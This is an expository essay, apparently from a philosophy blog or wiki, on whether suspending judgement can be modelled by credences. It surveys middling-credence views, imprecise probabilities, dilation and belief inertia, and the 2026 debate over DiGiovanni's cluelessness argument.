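Someone who is neutral about whether minds came before matter favours neither answer, so if belief comes in degrees, it is natural to put them in the middle of the scale. Richard Dawkins's scale of opinions about God puts the "completely impartial agnostic" at exactly 50 per cent (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *On the suspension of belief and disbelief*, 2011).

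Requiring a credence of exactly one half for suspended judgement is too strict, as del Rio (2022) shows in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*. If 501 of 1,001 lottery tickets win, a ticket-holder's credence in winning should be about 0.5005, and it would be absurd to say that this person is no longer neutral. Those who define suspension in terms of credence therefore usually allow a range. On this *middling-credence view*, suspending judgement is having a credence too low for belief and too high for disbelief, perhaps anything between 0.1 and 0.9.

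The view appeals to people who think in probabilities because it puts belief, disbelief and neutrality on a single scale, and Bayes' rule shows when new evidence should move someone from one to another. It also distinguishes people who are neutral from those who have never considered the question and so have no credence. *Suspending is believing* acknowledges these strengths but rejects the view.

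### Twenty unrelated claims

Jane Friedman makes her main argument against the view in a second 2013 paper, *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief*. She starts from the premise that someone with no evidence for or against an ordinary claim may suspend judgement on it. Someone might have no evidence about twenty unrelated claims, such as that the number of ducks in the world is even or that the number of bricks in London is even. If each gets a credence of 1/2, the credence that all twenty are true is (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576, and the credence that at least one is true is about 0.999999.

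Nobody has counted the ducks or the bricks, so the person has learned nothing about whether all twenty claims are true. If they may suspend judgement on each claim, it seems they may also suspend judgement on the combination. The middling-credence view rules this out, because their credence in the combination would be about one in a million, which is not middling.

Widening the band doesn't solve the problem, because for any band that stops short of 0 and 1, the combination of enough claims will fall outside it. If the band runs from 0.0001 to 0.9999, the combination of thirteen claims still fits, since it has a probability of about 0.00012, but the combination of fourteen does not. So if suspending judgement is a matter of credence at all, it must be compatible with every credence except 0 and 1.

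Belief would then have to be certainty, but del Rio objects that it plainly is not. People believe their car is where they parked it, although they know someone could have stolen it. They are also surer of some beliefs than of others, which is one of the main reasons for introducing credences.

Friedman also argues that even a credence of 0 can be compatible with suspending judgement. A table could be exactly 2 metres long, or 2.1, or 2.01, and there are so many possible lengths that nearly all of them must get a credence of 0, or the total would exceed 1. Yet someone who knows nothing about the table may apparently suspend judgement on whether it is exactly 2 metres long.

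Against this, del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, compares two people with tickets. Philo has found a ticket and has no idea what it is for. Sophie has a ticket in a lottery with infinitely many tickets, as many as there are points on a line, and knows that exactly one will win. Neither has evidence that favours their own ticket, but Sophie knows how the possibilities are arranged and Philo does not. Philo can reasonably suspend judgement on whether his ticket will win. It is much less clear that Sophie may do the same, because she should be as confident as possible that hers will lose.

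The same distinction weakens the argument from twenty claims. Someone who knows that the claims are unrelated, and that each is as likely as its denial, knows that "all twenty numbers are even" describes one of 1,048,576 equally likely patterns. They need no further evidence to be almost certain that it is false, as they would with a lottery ticket's chance of winning. Whether they may also disbelieve it depends on how one resolves the lottery paradox. Friedman's argument is more persuasive with four claims. The credence that all four are true is 1/16, which is already outside a band of 0.1 to 0.9, but most people would say "probably not" rather than "no".

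del Rio has an example that is closer to real ignorance. An urn contains at least one marble, every marble in it is red or blue, and you know nothing else about it. You may surely suspend judgement on whether a given marble is blue, and also on whether all of them are. Suppose you then learn that there are twenty marbles. If you treat their colours as unrelated, the credence that all are blue is one in 1,048,576. If you instead treat all twenty-one possible mixtures as equally likely, from no blue marbles to twenty, it is one in 21. You have no reason to prefer one of these methods, so it is hard to see why any single number should represent your state of mind.

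### Two coins

Suppose you have tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair. Another coin is bent, but you don't know which way or how much. You should probably give heads a credence of 1/2 for both coins, but you know far more about the first.

John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called this difference the *weight* of evidence. Probability depends on which way the evidence points, while weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. A new piece of evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but Keynes thought it always adds weight. He compared drawing a ball from an urn known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls with drawing one from an urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportions. The probability of white is 1/2 in both cases, but the weight is greater for the first urn.

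Someone who prefers single probabilities can reply that the difference appears in their other credences. If both coins land heads ten times in a row, the credence that the fair coin will land heads next stays at 1/2 or very close to it. If they began by treating every degree of bias in the bent coin as equally likely, their credence for that coin should rise to 11/12. Before any toss, they should also give the bent coin a probability of 1/3 of landing heads twice in a row, compared with 1/4 for the fair coin.

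This is a good reply, and it means that a credence of 1/2 on one question is only a small part of a person's opinion. But "every degree of bias is equally likely" is itself a definite opinion, and it raises the same difficulty as the cube factory, since one could instead spread credence evenly over another measure of the bias. The reply also fails for untestable claims, where a credence of 1/2 is at least as stable as the one about the fair coin, even though no evidence supports it.

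### Can a Bayesian be agnostic about quarks?

Bayesians hold that a reasonable person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule. Van Fraassen discusses whether such a person can suspend judgement on a scientific theory. His own view, constructive empiricism, is that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is right about what people can observe. On this view, a scientist can work with the theory of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and be agnostic about whether quarks exist.

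This seems difficult for a Bayesian. Suppose a Bayesian scientist starts with a credence of 0.01 that quarks exist, and ten predictions come true, each twice as likely if quarks exist as if they do not. The odds that quarks exist rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, a credence of 0.91, so on these figures the scientist goes from doubting quarks to believing in them.

Van Fraassen replies that a low probability does not represent agnosticism, because it is an opinion. He represents the agnostic's state of mind by a range of probabilities. Its upper limit is the probability of what the theory implies, since a theory cannot be more probable than its consequences. If the theory of quarks implies a result that the scientist thinks 30 per cent likely, the range runs from 0 to at most 0.3. If the result occurs, that upper limit no longer applies, but the lower limit stays at 0, so the theory's success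 never obliges the scientist to believe in quarks.

In 1998 the journal *Analysis* printed three papers in a row on this proposal. Bradley Monton's abstract on PhilArchive describes it as the view that a Bayesian is agnostic about a claim when their opinion is a range of probabilities whose lower limit is zero, and he argues that this view is inadequate. Alan Hájek proposed that one is agnostic when one's probability is not close to 0 or 1, with context determining what counts as close, or when one has a set of probabilities that includes some not close to either. Van Fraassen replied in *The Agnostic Subtly Probabilified*.

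The definition that Monton criticises gives strange results. Someone with a credence of exactly 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads would not count as agnostic about it, but someone whose range for God's existence ran from 0 to 0.001 would. Someone whose range for the existence of quarks ran from 0 to 0.3 would have a range of 0.7 to 1 for there being no quarks, and so would be agnostic about the claim that quarks exist but not about its denial. Friedman assumes that anyone who suspends judgement on a claim also suspends judgement on its denial, but notes that this is somewhat controversial and cites papers by Hájek and van Fraassen.

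Hájek's definition is closer to how people use the word, but it is a version of the middling-credence view and faces Friedman's argument. A Bayesian with single credences can also be neutral about quarks in Hájek's sense. A third possibility is that quarks do not exist but everything people can observe is exactly as if they did. Each successful prediction supports this as much as it supports quarks. If the scientist starts with a credence of 0.01 in each of the two, ten successes raise both to about 0.48. The scientist ends up believing in quarks only if quarks had a higher prior probability than this third possibility.

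### A set of probabilities

Many philosophers represent a person's opinion by an *imprecise credence*, a range or set of probabilities, because the evidence can be too weak to justify an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of whether the average temperature of the Earth's surface will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Nobody has evidence that would justify a probability of 0.75 rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497.

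In the usual version, the set contains many assignments, each giving a probability to every claim. Whatever is true of every assignment in the set is part of the person's opinion. In van Fraassen's example, a person thinks one claim exactly as likely as not and has no opinion about another. Every assignment in their set gives the first claim a probability of 1/2, while the probabilities assigned to the second cover the whole range from 0 to 1. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga rejects imprecise credences but considers sets a better way to represent them than plain ranges. One advantage is that a set also records how claims are connected. Someone with no idea how many of the urn's marbles are blue can still be certain that "some are blue" is at least as probable as "all are blue", because this is true of every assignment.

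When evidence arrives, the person applies Bayes' rule to each assignment separately. Suppose the probabilities of a claim range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the person then observes something four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The lowest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the highest from 0.8 to about 0.94.

The theory can therefore represent having no opinion as a very wide range of probabilities. It can also represent a partial opinion, such as a range from 0.6 to 1 for someone who hears only that the chance of rain is at least 60 per cent. The fair coin now gets exactly 1/2 for heads, while the bent coin gets a wide range around 1/2. The person who knows nothing about the urn can include the results of both methods of calculating the chance that all twenty marbles are blue, without choosing between them.

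However, very wide ranges make claims hard to compare. Del Rio considers the claim that a book on the desk will still be there a second from now. Almost anyone would be more confident of this than that the urn contains a blue marble. But if the range for the blue marble extends to 1, some assignments in the set give it a higher probability than the book, whose probability is slightly below 1. A person counts as more confident in one claim than in another only if every assignment gives it a higher probability, so this person is not more confident about the book. A range from 0.01 to 0.99 avoids this problem, but then the combination of several unrelated claims falls outside the range, as it did for the middling-credence view.

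### Learning that widens the range

Evidence can make a range wider, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and draws a marble from the urn, out of your sight. Your credence that the coin landed heads is exactly 1/2, and your range for the marble being blue is 0.1 to 0.9. The friend, who always tells the truth, has agreed to say "match" if the result is heads and blue or tails and red, and "no match" otherwise.

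One assignment in your set gives blue a probability of 0.2. On that assignment, you would expect 1,000 trials to produce 200 blue marbles and 800 red ones, with the coin landing heads in half of each group. That makes 100 trials with heads and blue, and 400 with tails and red. The friend says "match" in these 500 trials, and the coin lands heads in 100 of them. So after you hear "match", this assignment gives heads a probability of 0.2, the same as it gave blue. Every other assignment also ends up giving heads the probability it gave blue, so your credence in heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9.

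If the friend says "no match", the assignment that gave blue 0.2 gives heads 0.8, and the range is again 0.1 to 0.9. So you know before the friend speaks that either answer will make you lose your precise opinion about the coin. Someone who gave blue a single credence of 1/2 would stay at 1/2 for heads.

Critics think this shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences. They argue that evidence ought to be useful, and that it is odd to be so definite about the coin now if you know that any answer will make you vaguer. But the friend's answer connects the coin to the marble, about which you know almost nothing. The coin's fairness is a good guide only while you know nothing else that bears on how it landed, and hearing "match" gives you such information, so it seems reasonable to become less definite. Eva and Stern also show, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, that a much broader class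 of theories allows evidence to make a reasonable person less opinionated, so imprecise credences are not the only source of the effect.

### When the range never moves

Someone with no evidence about a claim may think every probability is still possible, and adopt the whole range from 0 to 1. Del Rio quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan in favour of this. But such a person may never learn anything, a problem known as *belief inertia*.

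Suppose new evidence is a thousand times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An assignment that gave the claim a probability of 0.5 now gives it 0.999, but one that gave it 0.001 now gives it about 0.5, and one that gave it one in a million now gives it about 0.001. However low a probability one picks, some assignment started low enough to have risen only to that value, so the range still covers the whole scale. It will still do so after a hundred more pieces of evidence like this one. A range that started at 0.01 to 0.99 would have moved to about 0.91 to 0.99999.

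Hájek uses the term "skeptical agnostics" for people whose range of probabilities for God's existence includes 0. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, objects that these people can never come to believe in God, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of exactly 0. Duncan is not a believer, but can imagine becoming one after hearing a booming voice from above and then seeing a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a problem about prime numbers posed in 1742, written in the sky. In Duncan's view, anyone whom no such experience could persuade is a dogmatist.

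Van Fraassen, on the other hand, intends this lack of movement, since he thinks a thorough agnostic stays vague whatever the evidence. This makes sense for a strictly untestable claim, where the rival hypotheses predict the same observations, as quarks and their perfect imitation do. But staying vague is clearly a fault in someone who wants to learn about a bent coin.

One remedy for inertia, developed by the statistician Peter Walley, is to admit only probability assignments that change at a certain speed as evidence comes in. Suppose the starting probability for heads in each assignment has the weight of two earlier tosses. If that probability is *t*, then after *n* tosses with *h* heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 2*t*) / (*n* + 2). Before the first toss, *t* can be anything from 0 to 1, so the person has no opinion. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the range is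 70/102 to 72/102, or about 0.69 to 0.71. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences.

The choice of two imaginary tosses still needs a justification, because the evidence about the coin does not show which number to use. With 2,000 imaginary tosses, the same 100 real tosses would leave a range of about 0.03 to 0.99. Many people adopt imprecise credences because they want their opinions to reflect only their evidence, and Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it is hard to avoid inertia without giving up that aim. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for evidentialists. A person with imprecise credences does not have to choose a single prior probability, but still has to choose which priors to take seriously.

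### Neutrality without a number

Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is not a degree of confidence. A person can be undecided and still favour one answer, so she prefers the word "indecision" to "neutrality". Someone who gives their lottery ticket a probability of 0.0001 of winning can be undecided about whether it will win. Her account also explains why it is irrational to believe a claim and suspend judgement on it at the same time, since the two attitudes conflict.

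Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, holds that suspending judgement is simply the lack of belief that results when someone considers a question and is unable to judge, with no extra attitude needed. In Guilielmo's example, a pedestrian sees a car approaching and cannot judge whether it will stop. Guilielmo doubts that the pedestrian has committed themselves to anything. The account fits this case well, and it also implies that Friedman's reader who is interrupted by the plumber has not suspended judgement, because the interruption, not an inability to judge, kept the reader from forming a belief.

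Raleigh holds in *Suspending is believing* that a person who suspends judgement believes that they cannot yet tell. He objects to Friedman that if suspending judgement is a separate attitude with no belief in it, it is unclear why weak evidence should make it reasonable. On his account, a person can suspend judgement after reading only part of the evidence or forgetting what it was, and they need not have any credence. But the account requires some ability to think about one's own knowledge, which makes it harder to say that a very young child or an animal could be agnostic.

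Whether one should be agnostic then depends on what counts as being able to "tell". If only observation counts, anyone who understands Sagan's claim about the invisible dragon should be agnostic about it. If a low prior probability also counts, one can believe that there is no dragon.

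## Can one hold no opinion when one has to act?

Someone who is agnostic about the invisible dragon in Carl Sagan's garage can ignore the question. But a patient who is undecided about whether an operation will help must still have it or go without, and someone undecided about God either prays or does not. Such cases may seem to show that nobody can remain without an opinion once they have to act.

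### James's forced choices

The classic argument for that conclusion is in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture in which the American philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Clifford. James uses "hypothesis" for anything that someone might believe and "option" for a choice between two hypotheses. An option is *genuine* if it meets three conditions.

- It is *live*, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. James expects "be a theosophist or be a Muslim" to leave his audience cold, but not "be an agnostic or be a Christian".
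- It is *forced*, meaning that there is no third course. Going out with an umbrella or without one is not forced, because one can stay at home. Accepting a truth or going without it is forced.
- It is *momentous*, meaning that the chance is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse. James's example is an invitation to join the explorer Fridtjof Nansen on an expedition to the North Pole. A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis can drop it without much harm, so that option is trivial.

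James holds that when the evidence cannot settle a genuine option, our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and loyalties, may and must settle it. He argues that leaving the question open "is itself a passional decision" and carries the same risk of missing the truth. People want both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, but someone who cares only about avoiding falsehood can do so by believing nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle for ever than to risk a single wound. He thinks that avoiding error should come first in most of science, where waiting does little harm, but not everywhere.

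James's permission to believe without sufficient evidence covers only questions that the evidence cannot settle. It does not cover whether two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars, which nobody can believe just by wishing it. Clifford's shipowner could not have used it either, since he could have sent for an inspector.

The standard objection is that a person can act on a possibility without believing it. Suppose a walker thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and would find getting soaked ten times as unpleasant as carrying an umbrella. The expected unpleasantness is 3 units without the umbrella and 1 with it, so the walker should take it, even while thinking that the day will probably stay dry. Elga has a similar example, in which a person with no settled view about the rain must choose between an uncomfortable poncho and a suede jacket that rain would ruin. If they put on the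 poncho, they learn only what they are wearing, which is no reason to become more confident of rain.

James partly answers this when he writes that "there is some believing tendency wherever there is willingness to act at all". On his view, the chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis believes it to that extent. But then the walker believes a little in rain and rather more in a dry day, which is just to have a credence of 0.3 in rain. In that sense of "believe", one can act on a claim while suspending judgement on it.

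James's case is stronger where the benefit comes from the belief itself. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal had argued that people should bet on God, since they could win eternal happiness and would lose very little. James thinks that someone who took up masses and holy water after such a calculation would lack real faith. If religion benefits only sincere believers, an agnostic who goes to church just in case God exists will miss those benefits. This is a reason to want to believe, but a person who accepts it may still be unable to, and it adds no evidence that the belief is true.

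### The apples on the tree

A modern version of the argument uses odds instead of belief. In *I don't know* (2006), the edited transcript of an online chat, a friend asks Eliezer Yudkowsky how many apples there are on a tree outside that neither of them has seen. "10 to 1000", he answers. He adds that if someone offered him a million dollars against one dollar on the tree's having fewer than 20 apples, he would accept. So he has given that possibility a significant probability, whether he admits it or not. In the same way, people who say "I don't know" about cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them, still either sign up or don't. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality, sums up the idea as "the null plan is still a plan". Yudkowsky thinks that people usually use "I don't know" as a cover for doing what they feel like without examining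 the guess they are acting on.

His friend then asks about something on which he has no information, such as an alien's name. Yudkowsky would apply the principle of indifference, giving every possible name the same probability. On any sensible list of names that probability is tiny, so he can safely advise a friend not to bet on "Vkktor Blackdawn".

Yudkowsky is right that people who say they have no idea usually have some idea. His answer about the apples depended on an unstated assumption that the tree was an apple tree in bloom, which came out when readers objected that it might well have no apples.

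But accepting the bet shows only that a person puts the chance above some minimum. Risking one dollar to win a million is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance is better than about one in a million. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.05 would accept, and so would someone whose credence ranged from 0.001 to 0.5. To get a single number, one would have to find the odds at which a person is just willing to take either side, and there may be no such odds.

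One of the readers gave an example from betting markets, where a contract pays 100 if an event happens. A trader might buy a contract on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 presidential election at 23 or less and sell it at 29 or more. For a contract on somebody recovering from cryonic suspension by 2040, the same trader might buy only at 8 or less, sell only at 44 or more, and do nothing at prices in between. The wider gap shows that the trader is less sure of the right price. Another reader answered that this is irrational, since at a price of 25 one should buy if one thinks the chance is above 25 per cent and sell if one thinks it is below. A third pointed out that risk and the cost of trading can justify doing nothing.

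### Two bets and a sure five dollars

Elga removes those complications by considering a person who cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so risk does not bother them. Their credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. They know they are about to receive two offers, one right after the other, and that their opinion about the rain will not change in between.

- Bet A: lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it does not.
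- Bet B: win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it does not.

Anyone who takes both bets wins $15 on one and loses $10 on the other, and so gains $5 whatever the weather.

For a person with a single credence *p* in rain, the expected gain from bet A is 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive if *p* is below 0.6. The expected gain from bet B is 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive if *p* is above 0.4. Every number is either below 0.6 or above 0.4, so this person will always want at least one of the bets.

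With the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain from bet A could be anywhere from −$5 to +$12.50, and the expected gain from bet B anywhere from −$7.50 to +$10. Neither bet is clearly good or clearly bad. Most of the rules philosophers have proposed for such people allow them to refuse bet A and then refuse bet B. They would then have nothing, when accepting both bets would have given them a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that perfect rationality requires a single number.

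Elga considers several ways out. The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45, and would then take both bets. But they would also have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, which should seem just as odd to someone who thought the evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.45. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow their range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that they would accept bet B. But refusing a bet is not evidence that it will rain.

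A third way out is to refuse bet A while planning to accept bet B, and then keep to the plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has already refused bet A, bet B offers her the same gains and losses as it would if she had never been offered bet A, and her opinion about the rain is the same too. Elga finds it mysterious that she should be free to refuse bet B in one situation and not in the other.

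The natural defence is to judge whole plans. The four plans are to take both bets, only A, only B, or neither. Taking both beats taking neither by $5 whatever happens, so nobody who chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it will refuse both. This defence requires giving up the attractive idea that only the future matters to a choice. That seems acceptable, because people who ignore their own plans can end up with a result they would never have planned.

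Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not shown that only single credences satisfy the principle behind the example.

Even if Elga is right, the bets do not show which credence a person should have. Elga says that the same evidence might permit several. Someone who accepts his conclusion but has no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.6 must still pick one, and Anthony DiGiovanni objects to picking without a reason.

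### DiGiovanni's case against the best guess

DiGiovanni (2025) wrote *Should you go with your best guess?* for people who want to do as much good as possible and count everyone equally, however far away or far in the future. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and explicit estimates to decide where money and work will do the most good. They usually advise making the best estimate one can and acting on it.

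His main example is whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up and governments time to prepare. It might also come too early to be useful, or restrain only the careful developers while reckless ones gained ground. After much thought, the person in the example cannot say that a pause is more likely to help than to harm, more likely to harm than to help, or equally likely to do either. If forced, they would guess that it helps, but the guess feels arbitrary.

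That feeling is central to the case. The person has reasons on both sides but nothing to show how much each should count. One weighting gives a probability of 0.55 and another gives 0.45, so choosing either number would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni therefore represents the person's opinion as a set of probability assignments, as other defenders of imprecise credences do. He admits that the edges of the set are arbitrary too, but he thinks real beliefs are vague and that a set misrepresents them less than a single number does.

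To make decisions he uses the *maximality rule*, under which one should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Suppose a successful campaign would do 10 units of good, one that backfired would do 10 units of harm, and the probability of success ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of campaigning then ranges from −4 to +4. Neither campaigning nor staying at home is better on every assignment, so the rule permits both.

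This differs from being indifferent, as DiGiovanni shows with what philosophers call *mild sweetening*. Suppose the person gives a little weight to how many people have signed an open letter calling for a pause, and the number rises from 34,000 to 40,000. If they had thought help and harm exactly equally likely, any evidence should lead them to favour one side. Suppose the extra signatures are 1.1 times as likely if a pause would help as if it would harm. A credence of 0.5 then rises to 0.52, and they should favour the campaign. But a range from 0.3 to 0.7 only shifts to about 0.32 to 0.72, which still includes numbers on both sides of one half, so they have no preference. DiGiovanni infers that research which settles only the easier parts of such a question may leave a person just as unable to answer it.

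To the argument that every choice implies odds, DiGiovanni replies that people may act for reasons unrelated to the odds. If the total consequences favour neither of two actions, a person can choose between them on other grounds, such as a duty not to harm people or to oppose present cruelty. They can also say which answer they would give if forced to, without adopting it as their belief. DiGiovanni rejects the suggestion that they should average the assignments in the set, giving more weight to those that seem more plausible, because choosing the weights would raise the same difficulty as choosing the original number.

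The maximality rule permits a great deal, and Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that it conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists recommend. He compares a charity that distributes bednets against malaria with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, and so the supply of resources, the number of wild animals, the pace of invention and perhaps the risk of human extinction. Some reasonable ways of weighing all this favour the wishes, so the rule permits giving to either charity. Some philosophers think this is reason enough to reject imprecise credences. DiGiovanni instead blames the ambition of the goal. On every sensible assignment of probabilities, wandering blindly into the road is more dangerous than using the pavement, so the rule gives the ordinary answer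 to ordinary questions.

DiGiovanni later gave a more general argument, which he summarised in *Cluelessness* (2026). It relies on people being unaware of most of the consequences of their actions.

1. To prefer one action to another because of its total consequences for everyone, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would rate it higher.
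2. If their picture of those consequences is too coarse, they have no basis for expecting that verdict, or the opposite one, or a tie.
3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.
4. So nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on this ground.

The conclusion leaves other grounds alone. Someone may still save a drowning child because the child needs help.

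### Dickens's five defences

Michael Dickens replied in August 2026 with five reasons for acting on one's best guess. The first is that the argument proves too much, because nobody can list everything that might follow from eating a sandwich either. DiGiovanni had said that people understand sandwiches well and have eaten many of them. Dickens answers that the dangers people are unaware of are by definition outside what they understand, so nobody can show that those dangers are small.

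DiGiovanni thinks the difference is one of degree. Any reasonable way of filling in the details favours eating the sandwich, while the verdict on the far future changes with the details one chooses. This seems right, since people have seen what happens after billions of meals and have never seen the far future. But nobody has checked all the reasonable ways, even for sandwiches. Deciding that a question is too uncertain for a best guess also takes judgement, so DiGiovanni cannot distrust every judgement that lacks a formal justification.

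Dickens's second defence is that people can have good reasons they are unable to state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. Ordinary people also do better than formal theories in some puzzles about choice. In one, a driver who can read faces perfectly offers a traveller stranded in the desert a lift in return for $100 on arrival. By most formal theories, a selfish traveller would not pay once safely in town, so the driver, seeing this, leaves them there. Ordinary people promise to pay, mean it, and get home. DiGiovanni says he never asked for a formal justification. He calls a guess arbitrary if the person's reasons, taken together, support it no better than they support another guess. An unstated reason could pass this test, and mathematicians have some evidence that theirs do, because proofs later confirm many of their hunches.

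The third defence is that Dickens expects theorists to solve the problem. They have made progress, for instance, on how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and he suspects that human brains already do something similar. He may be right, but the solution might give ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, and until theorists find one, expecting it is no reason to prefer a particular number.

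Fourth, Dickens places questions on a line that runs from dice, through world politics, to the far future, and he sees no principled point on it where forecasting becomes impossible. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on political questions, and he thinks that if their record up to 2025 is some guide to 2027, past experience can also be a weaker guide to later times. DiGiovanni does not need a sharp boundary, because he claims that the reasonable range widens the further along the line a question lies, until it covers both answers. Forecasters also soon learn whether they were right about 2027, while nobody has ever scored a forecast about the far future.

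The last defence is that unknown consequences cancel out in expectation, so one may act on the known ones. Dickens imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks him which weighs more. At first he expects no difference. Then she takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to him. He now thinks the left pile is probably still heavier, since a random object is more likely to come from the bigger pile.

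A critic objected that the pebble is far better evidence than anything Dickens had before, so the example does not test whether the earlier considerations balanced. Suppose instead that a light wind blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Someone who held that the earlier considerations balanced exactly would have to choose on the basis of the dust. That may be acceptable for the piles, because "left" and "right" are nearly interchangeable. The good and bad effects of a policy are not, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they balanced exactly. In a discussion under *Cluelessness*, a commenter answered that anyone who thinks the effects do not balance must have some information about which are greater, and should use it. But a person can doubt that two things are equal without knowing which is greater.

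### Chappell on difficulty and cluelessness

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, published later that month, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) accepts that it is often extremely hard to know what would be best, which he calls epistemic difficulty. A person in difficulty has not reached a conclusion but remains open to one. Cluelessness in the philosophical sense is the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they looked into it. Chappell thinks that the usual examples, which are full of competing considerations, show only difficulty, and that it is premature to close the inquiry.

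Chappell also thinks that DiGiovanni confuses how a person could arrive at a credence with what credence the evidence supports. There might be a correct number even though nobody has a reliable method for finding it, just as there are correct answers in philosophy but no method that reliably gives them. This is possible, but a correct number that one cannot find is not much use to someone who has to act tonight. Chappell answers that they should use their judgement and hold the result tentatively.

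He proposes that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. There are exceptions, but it would be strange to think a nuclear war is as likely to turn out well as badly. He is more confident of that than he is that DiGiovanni's premises are all true.

A critic replied by imagining "Anti-Richard", who agrees with Chappell about all the considerations but judges that a nuclear war would be good on balance, perhaps because the survivors would be wiser. The critic asked why anyone, including Chappell, should trust Chappell's judgement more. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure will settle this, just as none will settle why people should expect the future to resemble the past, and that one has to look at the claims and judge which is more credible. That is a good answer about nuclear war, where nearly everyone who looks will agree with him,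 but it is less reassuring about the pause, where informed people look at the same considerations and disagree.

Chappell's other argument comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In his example, you cannot rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, and adding $20 to either would not change this. Someone puts one ticket in each of two closed bags at random, then adds $20 to the bag on the right. You should take the right-hand bag, although you know that you would have no preference once you saw the tickets. So it can be reasonable to prefer an option that a better-informed version of yourself would not prefer. This counts against the first premise of DiGiovanni's argument as Chappell understands it, but not against the maximality rule. The right-hand bag offers the same even chance of each holiday as the left, plus $20, so it is better however one values the holidays, and the rule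 favours it too. DiGiovanni has said that his argument does not strictly depend on deferring to an idealised self.

### The competition of August 2026

The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique. The Forum received 76 essays and published a selection during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, who had worked with DiGiovanni on the earlier versions of his argument.

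Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 by arguing that people with imprecise credences can rule out more actions than DiGiovanni thinks. A person might be so unsure about a claim that their probabilities for it run from below 0.01 to above 0.99, and have to choose between saving 100 lives if the claim is true, saving 100 lives if it is false, and saving one life for certain. At the lowest probabilities the first action saves fewer than one life on average, and at the highest the second does, so the maximality rule permits saving just the one. Yet saving one life is not the best of the three actions at any probability.

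Suppose the person tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two actions. If the claim has probability *p*, they will save 100*p* lives on average after heads and 100(1 − *p*) after tails, or 50 overall, whatever *p* is. The coin toss is therefore better than saving one life for certain on every assignment. Thornley generalises this. Under some technical conditions, if an action is not best on any assignment, some way of randomising between other actions beats it on all of them. So people should choose an action that is the single best one on some assignment, such as the assignment they would give if forced to name numbers. This is almost the same as acting on a best guess.

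Thornley claims that many actual choices fail the test, such as giving $5 to Make-A-Wish, because nobody could show by reflection that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. One reader pointed out that the three amounts might be equally good, so $5 could fail to be better than both neighbours without always being worse than something. Clifton's more basic objection was that an action that is best on one assignment may be terrible on others, so he would give this support little weight against other moral reasons. He also found it odd to prefer tossing a coin between two actions to a third action if, however the coin landed, one would no longer prefer the result to the third action.

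In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding objects that under the maximality rule, a single probability assignment can remove a clear preference, even if all the others strongly favour the same action. He would let preferences come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected values by half the sum of the ranges' widths. If an action's range runs from −2 to 18, and doing nothing is worth exactly 0, the action scores 8/10, or 0.8. DiGiovanni's rule gives no preference here, since the range includes values below zero.

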